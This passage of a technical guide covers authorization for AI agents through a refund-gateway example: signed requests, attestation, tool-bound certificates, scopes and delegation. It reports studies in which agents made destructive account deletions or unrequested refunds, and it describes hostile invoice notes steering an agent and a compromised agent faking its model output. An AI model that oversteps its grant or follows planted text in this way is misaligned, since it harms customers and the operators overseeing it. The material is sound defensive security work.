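Fett and colleagues let servers run the checks on a DPoP proof in any order. But it makes sense to verify the signature before storing the nonce, because otherwise any program on the network could fill the store with invented nonces. The gateway must keep each nonce until the request's window closes, at most 65 seconds after arrival. At 100 requests a second, it would hold at most 6,500 nonces.

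| Attack on the signed request | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| Change the amount to 190 dollars | Body hash |
| Change the amount and replace the hash | Signature |
| Resend an exact copy after 10 seconds | Nonce |
| Resend an exact copy after 10 minutes | Creation time |
| Resend after 10 minutes with a new creation time | Signature |
| Sign a new request from a compromised adapter | None of checks 1 to 6 |

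The gateway needs both the timestamp and the nonce to reject a copied request. A copy that arrives after 10 seconds still has an acceptable creation time, so only the nonce stops it. After 10 minutes the gateway has deleted the nonce and rejects the copy because of its creation time. An attacker who intercepts the original request before it arrives can still deliver it up to a minute late, but the customer gets only the one refund the clerk intended.

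A standard DPoP proof, unlike this signature, would remain valid after the amount was changed because it does not cover the request body. Fett and colleagues deliberately left the body out to keep the method simple, and they rely on TLS to protect it. That is reasonable for a direct connection but weaker when a load balancer decrypts the traffic, because a compromised load balancer could alter the amount without invalidating the proof. The standard lets a deployment add fields to the proof, and a body hash is the obvious one for refunds.

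The nonce check also gets harder when the gateway runs on several servers. If four servers each keep their own list of used nonces, an attacker can resend the clerk's request to the other three and get three extra refunds. The servers need a shared list, which Fett and colleagues concede is not always feasible.

The request body should include a refund number, separate from the nonce, that stays the same across retries so that the payment service can recognise duplicates. Suppose the gateway issues a refund but its reply gets lost. If the adapter resends the same signed request, the gateway rejects it as a replay. If the adapter instead signs a new request with a new nonce, the customer may get a second refund unless the refund number identifies it as a duplicate.

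An attacker who compromises an adapter can also have it sign requests with future timestamps, then use them later without the key. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them on another machine, out of reach of the bank's audit controls. The gateway can prevent this by issuing its own unpredictable value and requiring it in every signature, because nobody can sign a value that hasn't been issued yet.

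### Getting the first credential

These proofs assume that the adapter already has a key. A new instance of the accounts assistant starts from a container image, a packaged copy of the software that is identical for all 50 instances. Anyone who can download the image could read a secret stored in it. Another service could deliver the secret at startup, but it would still need a way to tell which new process is genuine.

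Platform attestation uses evidence from the machine instead. The platform that runs the software reports facts about a process that the process cannot choose for itself. In SPIRE, it works like this:

1. The operator registers a rule. For example, a process that runs under the finance service account from a particular container image may have the accounts assistant's name.
2. A SPIRE daemon runs on each machine. The daemon must prove its own identity first, typically with a statement from the cloud provider that identifies the machine.
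3. The new instance starts without a secret and asks the local daemon for an identity.
4. The daemon gets the facts about the process from the operating system and the container platform, and compares them with the rule.
5. If they match, the instance receives a short-lived certificate and a private key, and SPIRE renews them before they expire.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, these checks prevent a rogue process on the same machine from requesting another program's credential. An agent can then use its certificate to obtain other credentials. HashiCorp's Vault, which stores secrets, has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21, so an agent doesn't need a separate password for it.

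Attestation moves the trust to whoever controls the platform. If the rule checks only the service account, anyone who can start a container under that account can obtain the accounts assistant's identity. Adding a hash of the container image to the rule restricts the identity to one build, but the operator has to update the rule with every release. In either case, the company should guard the right to deploy software in the finance environment as closely as the right to issue refunds.

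The laptops are harder, because the company doesn't run a comparable platform on them. An engineer could sign in once, and the laptop would then generate a key in its secure hardware and register the public half. Trust in that key depends on whether the sign-in was genuine and the laptop was uncompromised at the time.

### Three separate claims

Suppose an instance of the accounts assistant presents a valid certificate. Vendors sometimes call such an agent "verified", which can mean any of three things:

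- This caller holds the key. The handshake or signature proves it at the moment of the request.
- This caller runs the approved code. Attestation gives some evidence of this when it issues the certificate, if the operator's rule includes the image.
- This caller has the approved tools. Neither the key nor the image shows this, because an agent can connect to new tools while it runs.

The evidence that an adapter is running approved code is weaker than it looks. Otsuka and colleagues stress that current methods authenticate the container but not the model's weights or the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. Either can change while the container image stays the same, for instance if the adapter calls a model over the internet. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) add in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that tool descriptions also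 affect behaviour, since the model reads them to decide what to call. Someone can edit a description without changing any code or package version.

Special processors can attest to the code while it runs, which is stronger evidence than a check at startup. But Zhou (2026) argues in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that an agent on such hardware can still acquire new tools without anyone noticing. In his example, an agent approved to write code and run unit tests adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its key and ordinary certificate remain valid.

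### Binding a certificate to a tool set

Zhou proposes a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's approved tools. The issuer lists each tool's identifier, version, permissions and code hash, then hashes the whole list. The certificate also specifies the model and limits what the agent can pass on to sub-agents.

When the agent asks for access, the verifier checks the chain of signatures back to a trusted root and confirms that each certificate in the chain grants no more than the one above it. It then hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the certificate. The hash excludes conversation history and user preferences, so ordinary use does not change it. Finally, the verifier checks that the certificate covers the sensitivity of the requested credential and has not been revoked.

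If someone connected an email tool to the accounts assistant, the hashes would differ and the gateway would refuse all the assistant's requests, including refunds, until a person approved a new certificate. A harmless tool update has the same effect. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates would need 520 certificate operations a year. These take little computing, but a person who has to approve that many changes will not read them all carefully. Zhou suggests reducing the number by allowing version ranges, but this also allows unreviewed updates within each range.

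Zhou tested the design against nine attacks, such as forged certificate chains and replaced tools, in unit tests, and the software handled all nine correctly. He describes these as tests of the algorithm, not of resistance to real attackers. He then staged seven attacks in a working pipeline of five agents that made live calls to Claude models, and the system detected all seven. Certificate checks caught five, including an added tool and an agent that used a different model from the one in its certificate, and a tamper-evident log caught one.

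The remaining attack is relevant to the claim about approved code because an agent with a correct certificate secretly returned text chosen by the attacker instead of running its model. The system detected this by rerunning the declared model on the stored input and comparing the outputs. This check happens after the event, so it could expose a fraudulent refund but not prevent it. It also needs a model that gives consistent answers. Zhou's measure of agreement between repeated runs, where 1 means identical text, ranged across nine models from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5.

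The system raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs with 630 tool calls, though with only 90 runs the true rate could be as high as 3.3% per run. It added about 10 milliseconds to a 60-second run. In a comparison, OAuth was credited with none of the seven detections, as expected, because it does not check tools or models. Since the designer also chose the attacks, the perfect score shows that the mechanism works as intended but is little evidence of how it would handle attacks he did not think of.

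The design has several gaps. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a provider can change the code without changing the hash. The scheme also assumes that certificate issuers are honest. A tool that runs arbitrary code can have an approved hash and still do almost anything.

The comparison also needs a truthful list of current tools. A compromised runtime could report the approved list and use other tools. The refund gateway can detect this when a call passes through it, because the call identifies the requested tool, but not when the agent reaches a tool by another route.

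### One authorization call over mutual TLS

Oswal and Cadeddu describe a simpler design that their company, Aurite AI, runs in a small number of private pilots. A sidecar, a helper program that runs beside each agent, uses platform attestation to obtain a certificate that expires within minutes. Before acting, the agent makes a single authorization call over mutual TLS.

The governance layer takes the agent's identity from the connection's certificate, checks the proposed action and its parameters against the customer's policy, and returns a decision. It also checks a kill switch on every call, so an operator can stop a compromised agent at its next action even if its certificate is still valid. The agent carries out approved actions itself, so this design depends on the agent being unable to act without approval.

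The same layer governs the vendor's own background agents, which alone may perform certain internal actions. These actions have their own names, but any caller could use one in a request, so the authorization service checks that the certificate belongs to an internal agent before accepting the action.

Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge several drawbacks of their design. Each action waits for a network round trip, a policy check and a write to the log. If the governance layer goes down, every governed agent stops. A governed agent needs several times the code of an ungoverned one, although most of that code is reusable. The sidecar is the largest obstacle to adoption, since each agent needs an extra container, a shared volume, a registration entry and a change to its deployment. They report no measurements of security or speed, so the pilots show only that the design can run.

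They also found components that reported a healthy status while doing nothing, including a log checker that verified no records for 50 days. The authorization call doesn't yet include their software for checking what an agent is made of, so an agent with a maliciously altered dependency would still authenticate successfully.

### Identity comes from the proof

The governance layer must derive the caller's identity from the verified proof and ignore any identity in the request body. Oswal and Cadeddu apply this rule to mutual TLS, and it holds equally for the other proofs. For the signed refund request, the gateway looks up the key accounts-17, finds the accounts assistant's registration record and applies its 200-dollar limit.

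Even when requests are signed, the gateway should identify the adapter by its key's registration, not by a name in the request body. Suppose the coding assistant's adapter sends a refund request with the body field "agent" set to "accounts-assistant" and signs it with its own key. The signature is valid, and it proves that the coding assistant's adapter wrote the false name. A gateway that reads the name from the body applies the accounts assistant's limit of 200 dollars, while one that uses the key's registration applies the coding assistant's limit of zero. The gateway can log the mismatch, which may reveal a misconfigured or compromised adapter, but the field should not affect the decision.

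The clerk's name in the body deserves no more trust without separate evidence, such as the codes on user messages in Kodathala's aiAuthZ.

A request may also contain more than one valid proof. The coding assistant's adapter could connect with its own certificate and present a bearer token stolen from the accounts assistant, and each would pass its own check. Fett and colleagues describe a similar weakness in DPoP, where only the shared TLS connection links the proof to the client's authentication. The gateway must therefore confirm that every proof in a request belongs to the same adapter, and refuse the request otherwise.

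## Setting the scope of each identity

After the gateway identifies the adapter that sent a request, it must still decide whether to allow the request. The adapter's registration record, the clerk's own permissions, the task and the company's current rules each set a limit, and the gateway should allow a request only if it falls within all of them.

### Four limits on one request

Think of a permission as a set of operations. Each operation includes its arguments, so a refund of 140 dollars and a refund of 190 dollars are separate members of the set. The effective permission E is the intersection of four sets, meaning the operations that all four contain:

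E = A ∩ U ∩ T ∩ P

Here A is the adapter's registered maximum, U is what the user may do, T is what the grant for the current task covers, and P is what current policy allows.

Suppose the clerk works in the northern region and may read that region's invoices, refund them up to 500 dollars and edit its customers' addresses. The clerk asks the accounts assistant to refund the 140-dollar duplicate charge on invoice 4471, compare that charge with the original on invoice 4398, and correct the customer's address. The task grant covers those three jobs but does not specify where the refund should go. The adapter's registration allows it to read any invoice and refund up to 200 dollars. Company policy currently forbids refunds to bank accounts added in the last seven days.

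| Operation | A | U | T | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 140 dollars on invoice 4471 to the original card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Correct the customer's address | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read invoice 4398, which belongs to another region | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Refund 140 dollars on invoice 5120 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Refund 140 dollars on invoice 4471 to a bank account added today | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

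Each refused operation fails exactly one test, so a gateway that skipped that test would allow it. Without A, the assistant could edit customer records, which nobody approved it to do. Without U, the clerk could use the assistant to read another region's invoices, which would make the assistant a confused deputy. Without T, the assistant could refund any invoice in the region while answering a question about one. Without P, the refund could go to the new account named in the customer's note on invoice 4471.

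If the gateway cannot determine one of the sets, it should treat that set as empty and refuse the request. For example, a nightly job has no signed-in user, so the operator should give it a service account with its own permissions instead of leaving out U.

OpenPort, the gateway protocol by Zhu and colleagues, uses a similar rule. A request must pass six tests, which cover the credential, the network address, the rate limit, scope, policy and the boundary between customers' data. The gateway runs them in a fixed order, and the first failure determines the error code, so an operator can tell a missing scope from a policy refusal. The rule has no separate test for the task, so an OpenPort gateway would have to express the limit to invoice 4471 as policy.

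The intersection applies to one operation at a time, so it cannot limit a total. Five refunds of 180 dollars would each pass a limit of 200 dollars per refund but add up to 900 dollars. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a task that permits one purchase, which the main agent hands to two purchasing agents. Each is allowed to buy one item, so together they buy two. The paper proposes a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the allowance before acting. The gateway must check the remaining amount and reserve it in one indivisible step, or two agents could reserve the same remaining amount.

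### Levels of precision

A grant can cover a whole service or a single refund. The table shows what the accounts assistant could still do under each kind of grant.

| Level | Example grant | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole service | Use the payment service | Refunds, new charges, payouts and changes to settings |
| Tool | Call the refund tool | A refund of any amount on any invoice |
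| Resource | Refund invoice 4471 | A refund of any amount on that invoice, to any account |
| Argument | Refund up to 140 dollars on invoice 4471 to the original card | Smaller refunds, and repeated ones unless something counts them |
| One exact action | Refund 140 dollars on invoice 4471 to the original card, once | That refund, even if the clerk was wrong to request it |

For the coding assistant, the argument to check is often a file path. The gateway should resolve the path before comparing it with the grant, because a path such as `docs/../deploy/settings` starts in the permitted `docs` folder but resolves to a location outside it.

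*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, reports that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but by default do not authorize each call. With such a framework, an assistant that has the refund tool can issue any refund unless another component checks the call.

Surapani and colleagues also ask whether the current step needs the tool at all and how much of the tool's output the model should receive, neither of which the table covers. The accounts assistant can compare two charges without seeing the customer's full bank details, so the gateway can remove those details from the result.

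### Why a scope string cannot hold a dollar limit

The gateway checks only whether the token contains the OAuth scope that the tool requires, such as `refunds:write`, so the same token passes for a $140 refund and a $9,000 one.

If the company invented a scope called `refunds:write:200`, the gateway would need special code to extract the number and compare it with the refund amount, and the sign-on service couldn't interpret the limit. Limiting refunds to one invoice would require a new scope for every invoice.

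A structured authorization request has fields for these limits. The OAuth standard for such requests, RFC 9396, lets a client send a list of JSON objects in a parameter called `authorization_details`. Each object has a type, and the service that defines the type decides which other fields it has. The accounts adapter could request this:

```
{
  "type": "customer_refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "identifier": "invoice-4471",
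  "max_amount": {"currency": "USD", "amount": "140.00"},
  "destination": "original_card"
}
```

The sign-on service can show the clerk the invoice and amount before approval, then attach the approved details to the token. The gateway checks each refund against those details. Both services must be built to handle the `customer_refund` type, because RFC 9396 defines the container and a few common fields but not the refund type itself. Model Context Protocol also doesn't list RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on, so the company would have to add support for it.

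The other option is to keep the scope coarse and put the limit in a policy engine, which evaluates rules against each request. Zhu and colleagues do this in OpenPort, which treats scopes as fixed labels and adds policy rules for the permitted records, the range of dates a query may cover, and the fields to hide in the result. For the refund gateway, a rule would let the accounts assistant call the refund tool only if the amount is 200 dollars or less.

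The policy engine suits the standing 200-dollar limit because a change to the limit applies to the next request, while a limit inside a token normally lasts until the token expires. The structured request suits the 140-dollar limit on invoice 4471 because that limit differs for every task and the clerk should see it.

Either kind of limit can be lost when one component hands work to another. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to one recipient, Alice. The policy records both limits, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service checks that credential correctly and would still deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang therefore require that everything the credentials and checks together allow fall within the approved policy. In the refund example, the payment service receives a general company credential, so the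 gateway must check the amount, invoice and destination before using that credential.

### How an MCP client gets its scopes

MCP uses ordinary scope strings and lets a client acquire them as it needs them. Suppose the refund gateway is an MCP server and the accounts adapter connects for the clerk without a token. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The adapter asks to read invoice 4471. The gateway returns error 401 with the address of its metadata and, if it follows the recommendation, the scope that the request needs, `invoices:read`.
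2. The adapter asks the sign-on service for a token with that scope. If the gateway named no scope, the adapter requests every scope in the metadata's `scopes_supported` list. If there is no list, it leaves the scope out of its request.
3. The clerk approves, and the adapter reads the invoice with its new token.
4. The adapter asks for the refund. The gateway returns error 403 with the code `insufficient_scope` and names `refunds:write` as the missing scope.
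5. The adapter combines the scopes it requested earlier with the new one and asks for a token with both. This is called step-up authorization.
6. The clerk approves again, and the adapter retries the refund. After a few failures it should give up and treat the refusal as permanent.

The adapter needs the union in step 5 because the gateway may name only the scope for the current operation. A new token with `refunds:write` alone could issue the refund but not read the next invoice. Because the client combines the scopes, the gateway also does not have to keep track of which scopes each client has. The gateway should name in one response every scope that an operation needs, so the clerk does not have to approve them one by one.

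An adapter that acts on its own account may abort instead of attempting the step-up, which makes sense for a nightly job with nobody present to approve it.

Any client that tries an operation can receive the error in step 4, which names the scope the operation requires. If the coding assistant's adapter calls the refund tool, the error names `refunds:write`, and a client that follows the protocol will then request that scope. The sign-on service must refuse because the scope is outside that adapter's registered maximum. If the service issues whatever scope the client requests and a user approves, A in the formula no longer limits the adapter's access.

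Step-up also adds scopes but never removes them. A clerk who issues one refund in the morning may spend the afternoon reading invoices with a token that can still issue refunds. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures the authority that agents keep after using it, states: "Pointwise authorization and lifecycle least privilege are different properties." Each call can be authorized while the agent holds far more authority than its current work needs. The task term T limits the damage at the gateway, because a refund outside the current task fails even with the right scope. The adapter could also discard its token after each task and start again with `invoices:read`.

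Requesting scopes one step at a time could give an agent broader total access than planning the whole job first, but this appears to be rare. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this on 23,448 workflows generated from Google's published tables of scopes. In 98.8% to 99.5% of them, step-by-step requests reached a smallest grant for the whole workflow.

### Requesting every listed scope

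Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should request only the scopes they need, but a client that has received no guidance should request every scope on the server's list. The effect depends mostly on what the server publishes. Suppose the accounts adapter needs to read one invoice through a gateway with eight scopes. Two are for finance (`invoices:read` and `refunds:write`), and six are for engineering, including one for deploying software.

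| What the gateway provides | What the adapter requests |
|---|---|
| The 401 response names `invoices:read` | One scope |
| No scope in the response, and a list containing only `invoices:read` | One scope |
| No scope in the response, and a list of all eight | Eight scopes |
| No scope in the response and no list | No named scope, so the sign-on service chooses |

With all eight scopes, anyone who steals the accounts adapter's token can deploy software.

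The Model Context Protocol's security guidance explains why a client falls back to requesting all of a server's scopes. A general-purpose client, such as a desktop assistant that connects to any server its user picks, usually lacks the information to choose among them. Requesting them all avoids repeated prompts and leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user at the consent page.

This describes the client's problem fairly, but it assumes that someone other than the client will reduce the request. The same guidance describes an attack in which a server lists every scope, a client requests them all, and an attacker steals the token. Its first example of a common mistake is publishing all possible scopes in `scopes_supported`, a list that, according to the specification, is meant for basic functions only. The fallback is therefore safe if the list is short or the authorization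 server trims the request, but unsafe if the only remaining check is a user who must review eight unfamiliar scope names.

The company can avoid the problem at its own gateway. It should name a scope in every 401 response, limit the published list to `invoices:read` or a similarly harmless scope, and have the sign-on service remove any scope outside the adapter's registration. With that filtering, the accounts adapter would receive at most two scopes even if all eight were listed. The adapter must accept a token with fewer scopes than it requested, which OAuth allows.

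### Showing each agent only its own tools

An agent does not need to see tools that it may not call. OpenPort's tool list follows this rule, where a is a registered caller and t is a tool:

VisibleTools(a) = { t : ReqScopes(t) ⊆ Scopes(a) and PolicyAllows(a, t) }

The coding assistant lacks `refunds:write`, which the refund tool requires, so its tool list would omit the refund tool. Error messages should not reveal the names of restricted tools either, since an attacker who controls an agent could use those names to learn what the gateway protects.

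Hiding a tool removes it from the model's options, but a program can still guess the tool's name and call it. OpenPort therefore repeats the scope and policy checks on every call.

Zhu and colleagues tested version 0.1.0 of their reference software. All 20 unit tests passed, and 80 malformed requests produced no server errors. These tests provide little evidence about the tool list. The coverage table shows that the gateway refuses to give its list to an unauthenticated caller, but does not cover whether two callers with different scopes receive the correct lists. The protocol describes this check, and an adopter could run it in a few minutes by comparing the lists for the accounts and coding assistants.

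Skilder, a company that sells agent software, goes further by having the agent ask for its tools. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) describe their company's design in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The agent starts with four general tools and a short list of roles, such as first-line support, and must "learn" a role to receive its instructions and tools. A router executes every call, rejects any tool outside the learned roles, and enforces limits such as a maximum refund.

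They compared this with two other arrangements. In the flat arrangement, the model sees every tool from the start, with no router limiting access. In the multi-agent arrangement, a coordinator passes work to specialist agents. Six models each ran most of the scenarios ten times, using a simulation of Skilder's authorization layer and made-up customer data.

In one scenario, a user asked a support agent to delete accounts and claimed a manager had approved it. The flat arrangement made a destructive call in 23 of 60 trials, and the multi-agent arrangement in three. Skilder made none because its sessions were limited to the support role. A multi-agent arrangement without access to the administration specialist also made none, so the protection came from removing the tools, which either design can do.

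In another scenario, similar to the refund example, a user demanded an immediate refund of 1,200 dollars when the support role had a limit of 500. The correct response was to escalate the request without refunding anything. Under the flat arrangement, the model issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. Under Skilder, no refund exceeded 500 dollars, but only one attempt above the limit reached the router, so the limit was tested only once. In nine Skilder trials, the model issued a 500-dollar refund that nobody had requested, and the router allowed it because it was within the role's limit. A task grant for exactly 1,200 dollars would have blocked these refunds because the amount did not match, and the role's limit would still have blocked a refund of 1,200.

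The researchers also tested a rule that blocked refunds until the agent had offered two other remedies. Without the rule, the agent issued a premature refund in nine of 30 flat trials and five of 30 Skilder trials, so role discovery may have reduced premature refunds, though 30 trials are too few to be sure. With the rule, the agent issued no premature refunds in either arrangement. Correct completions rose from 20 to 27 of 30 in the flat arrangement and fell from 25 to 24 in Skilder.

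Discovery also lowered some models' pass rates. In one task, the model had to notice without a prompt that it needed two roles. The six models passed an average of 63.3% of trials with Skilder and 58.3% with the flat list. But GPT-5.5 fell from 100% with the flat list to 70% with Skilder, and Qwen 3.5 fell from 30% to zero.

Learned roles stay available for the rest of the session, so they accumulate as MCP scopes do. An agent can learn any role in its session's catalogue without asking a person, so the catalogue is the effective limit on its access. The operator should therefore choose the catalogue for the task instead of offering every role the company has.

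### A grant for one exact action

The narrowest grant permits one action with fixed arguments and works once. KedgeFlow, a design for agents that manage computing infrastructure, issues such grants. He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, separate the agent, which proposes actions, from a controller that approves them and a gateway that carries them out. Applied to the refund, the design would work like this:

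1. The adapter submits a fixed proposal to refund 140 dollars on invoice 4471 to the original card.
2. The controller checks the proposal against policy and supporting evidence, such as a record of the duplicate charge. It does not accept the agent's own claim that someone approved the refund.
3. The controller signs a grant that names the user, the calling program, the action, the arguments, the intended gateway and an expiry time. The grant refers to a single-use allowance in a shared store.
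4. The adapter sends the refund request with the grant. The gateway checks that they match exactly.
5. The gateway marks the allowance as used in one indivisible step, checks current policy again, and sends the refund.
6. If the reply is lost, the gateway records the outcome as unknown and the allowance stays used. The agent cannot try again with the same grant.

If the agent changed the amount to 190 dollars, the request would fail in step 4 and the allowance would remain unused.

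He and Yu tested whether simultaneous requests could use an allowance twice. They made 6,560 attempts on 82 allowances, and exactly one attempt per allowance succeeded. In a separate test, 32 simultaneous gateway calls produced one change at the target. When the target made a change but its reply failed, a second call made no further change. The gateway also refused requests with altered arguments or a grant meant for another gateway.

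These results support the single-use mechanism under favourable conditions. The shared store had three members on one computer, the target was a mock, and scripted components stood in for much of the approval process. He and Yu did not test what happens when the store crashes or loses its majority. The single-use rule applies to each allowance, not to the business action behind it, so if the controller approved the same refund twice, it would create two allowances and the customer could receive 280 dollars.

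In another test, a deliberately permissive policy approved a harmful action, and the gateway carried it out correctly. An exact grant guarantees that the gateway performs the action that was approved. Whether the approval was right depends on the policy and the evidence, and a false note on an invoice can make the evidence wrong and cause the policy to produce the wrong decision.

### Choosing scopes from the task

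A clerk who writes "refund the duplicate on 4471" will not also fill in a form listing scopes, so several systems try to derive the task grant automatically.

MiniScope, a 2025 framework, starts from the agent's proposed plan. According to Xu, it orders the OAuth scopes of ten applications by which scopes contain others. It then solves an integer program, an optimisation in which each scope is either included or excluded, to find the set with the lowest total weight that covers the plan, and asks the user to approve the result. Given a plan, a weight for each scope and accurate tables, the solver's answer is exact, so any errors come from those inputs.

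The access an agent needs depends most on the plan it chooses. Zhou and Zhang compare an agent that processes approved records locally with one that retrieves a larger set and sends it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary to carry it out, so an optimiser cannot remove any, even though the task can be done without the extra access. They recommend that an agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing grant and ask for more access only if it finds none.

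A task may also have no single smallest grant. Xu tested this with tasks generated from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, there were at least two minimal sufficient grants, neither of which contained the other. The figure was 3.2% for Google tasks based on related methods. For example, to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use a BigQuery scope that covers 286 methods and allows writing, or a read-only scope that covers 565 methods across far more services. The safer choice depends on whether the company worries more about data being changed or leaked.

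Vendors' risk ratings often fail to distinguish broad permissions from narrow ones. For example, Microsoft gives its highest risk rating to two permissions that would each suffice for the same task, although one allows access to 355 endpoints and the other to 11.

Xu then asked six leading models to choose from lists that mixed minimal and larger grants. The results depend on the definition of an error:

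| Result in 1,708 choices | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose a minimal grant, with nothing removable | 99.0% |
| Chose the grant that was smallest on all four risk measures | 66.7% |
| Chose a grant that another option matched or beat on every measure | 22.1% |

The four measures count operations, writes, services reached and administrative powers. The models erred 1% of the time when measured by operations, but passed over an equal or better option in more than a fifth of cases when measured by administrative powers. Their task was also easier than a deployed system's would be, because the sufficient grants were already on the list.

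*SkillScope* (2026) addresses the related problem of excess authority in skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents. Its detector reached an F1 score of 94.53% and confirmed that 6,590 of 68,312 skills (9.6%) were over-privileged. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, so it does not show which was more common. The difference matters for a refund gateway because a missed case leaves excess authority in place, while a false alarm blocks the clerk's work.

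An automatic selector can also be manipulated if it reads hostile text first. If the accounts assistant proposes its own grant after reading invoice 4471, the customer's note can influence the grant. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a harness for coding agents that avoids this by fixing a ceiling on authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Sub-agents can receive authority only within that ceiling. The accounts assistant could do the same by deriving its grant from the clerk's message alone. Later text could still misdirect the assistant within the grant, but could not widen it.

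That protection has a drawback when the clerk's message is vague. "Fix the problem on 4471" does not mention a refund, so a grant based on it would be either too narrow to finish the job or broad enough to cover guesses about what the clerk wants. Surapani and colleagues raise the same concern about task-based scoping and note that there is no agreed way to evaluate these systems. They want developers to report false refusals and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented.

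### Tight scopes and repeated prompts

Approval prompts can quickly become a burden on users. Suppose the clerk handles 40 refunds a day, and each takes three calls: one to read the disputed invoice, one to read the original charge and one to issue the refund. A prompt before every call would interrupt the clerk 120 times a day. A prompt for each refund would reduce that to 40, and a single broad approval at sign-in would reduce it to one.

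A clerk who sees 120 prompts will soon approve them without reading. Asking for every scope at once is also a problem, because users decline consent pages that list too many, according to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, which gives no figures for this. The guidance recommends that a server request the scopes for the current operation and related ones that people commonly use with it. This makes tokens slightly broader but reduces the number of prompts.

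For refunds, that would mean approving `invoices:read` and `refunds:write` together. This is reasonable if the gateway also enforces the amount and the task, because the scope is then only an outer limit, but not if the scope is the only check.

A tight grant does not always need a new prompt. The clerk's request for a 140-dollar refund on invoice 4471 can serve as approval for all three calls, provided the gateway can verify that it came from the clerk. Zhou and Zhang recommend reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and asking again only when the agent needs more authority or the request is ambiguous. If one refund in 20 goes beyond the original instruction, the clerk sees two prompts a day. Each prompt can show what has changed, such as a new bank account for the refund.

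In OpenPort, a write request normally creates a draft for a person to approve, and the agent cannot approve it with its own credential. At 40 refunds a day, the company would have 40 drafts to review. To reduce that number, an administrator can allow named tools to run automatically for a limited period. The company could let refunds to the original card run automatically during office hours and send every other refund to a reviewer.

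The operator can judge the balance from the gateway's logs by measuring the number of prompts per task, the number of refusals that staff later overturned, and the share of prompts approved within a second or two. If clerks approve nearly every prompt almost instantly, the prompts no longer work as a check. The company should then narrow the automatic limits and reserve prompts for the few refunds that need a decision.

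## Carrying a user's authority through the adapter

One of the four limits on a request is what the user may do, so the gateway needs evidence of who the user is. The adapter's credential doesn't supply that evidence, because the same adapter works for every clerk. The adapter can pass on the clerk's authority in two ways. With impersonation, it uses the clerk's own credential, so its requests look exactly like the clerk's. With delegation, it presents a token that names both the clerk and the assistant.

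### One refund in two logs

Under each method, the gateway would log the 140-dollar refund like this:

```
Impersonation:
10:00:01 user=clerk-27 action=issue_refund invoice=4471 amount=140.00

Delegation:
10:00:01 user=clerk-27 actor=accounts-assistant action=issue_refund invoice=4471 amount=140.00
```

The first entry would be identical if the clerk had issued the refund by hand, so nobody could tell whether the clerk or the assistant made a mistake. The gateway also can't apply the assistant's own limit of 200 dollars. It applies the clerk's 500-dollar limit instead, so a 450-dollar refund passes. To stop a misbehaving assistant, the company has to lock the clerk's account.

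*Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Japanese coverage of the post in @IT, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, adds that sharing a user's credentials creates legal and privacy problems in fields such as payments and health records, where a company must be able to show who acted.

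### How an MCP client gets a token for the clerk

Suppose the refund gateway is a remote MCP server that requires authorization. Under the July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol, the adapter obtains a token for the clerk as follows:

1. **Discovery.** The adapter sends a request without a token. The gateway returns error 401 with the address of its metadata, which names the authorization server, here the company's sign-on service. The adapter then fetches the sign-on service's own metadata.
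2. **Client identification.** The adapter uses the client ID from its registration.
3. **PKCE.** The adapter generates a random secret, the verifier v, and computes a challenge c = BASE64URL(SHA-256(v)). It sends c now and keeps v for later. If the sign-on service's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE, the adapter must stop.
4. **Resource parameter.** The adapter adds `resource=https://gateway.example.com` to its request, to specify where it will use the token. It also records the sign-on service's issuer identifier, a web address that identifies the service.
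5. **Approval.** The adapter opens the clerk's browser at the sign-on service. The clerk signs in and approves, and the service sends the browser back to the adapter with a one-time code and, if it follows the recommendation, its issuer identifier in a field called `iss`.
6. **Issuer validation.** The adapter compares `iss` with the identifier it recorded, character by character. Even an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch, and the adapter must then discard the response.
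7. **Token issue.** The adapter sends the code, v and the resource parameter to the sign-on service. The service hashes v, checks that the result equals c, and returns an access token.
8. **Audience check.** The adapter sends the token in a header with every request, and the gateway confirms that the sign-on service issued the token for this gateway.

The audience check in step 8 depends on how the sign-on service sets the token's audience. MCP clients must send the resource parameter whether or not the service supports it, and a service that ignores the parameter may issue a token with no audience or with the same audience for every application. The gateway should refuse such a token unless it can verify in another way that it is the intended recipient. If an operator turns the check off to get the connection working, any application that holds one of the clerk's tokens can use it at the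 refund gateway.

A token from this flow usually identifies both the clerk and the client that requested it. For a single assistant, the gateway can therefore write the delegation log entry from an ordinary OAuth token, as long as it records both fields.

Authorization remains optional in MCP, and local servers should take credentials from their environment. An engineer might start the coding assistant's local server with a personal access token in an environment variable. Every call then goes out under the engineer's name, which is again impersonation. @IT reports that NIST warns against running local agents with the full rights of the user's account and suggests confining them in hardened runtimes or strict container sandboxes.
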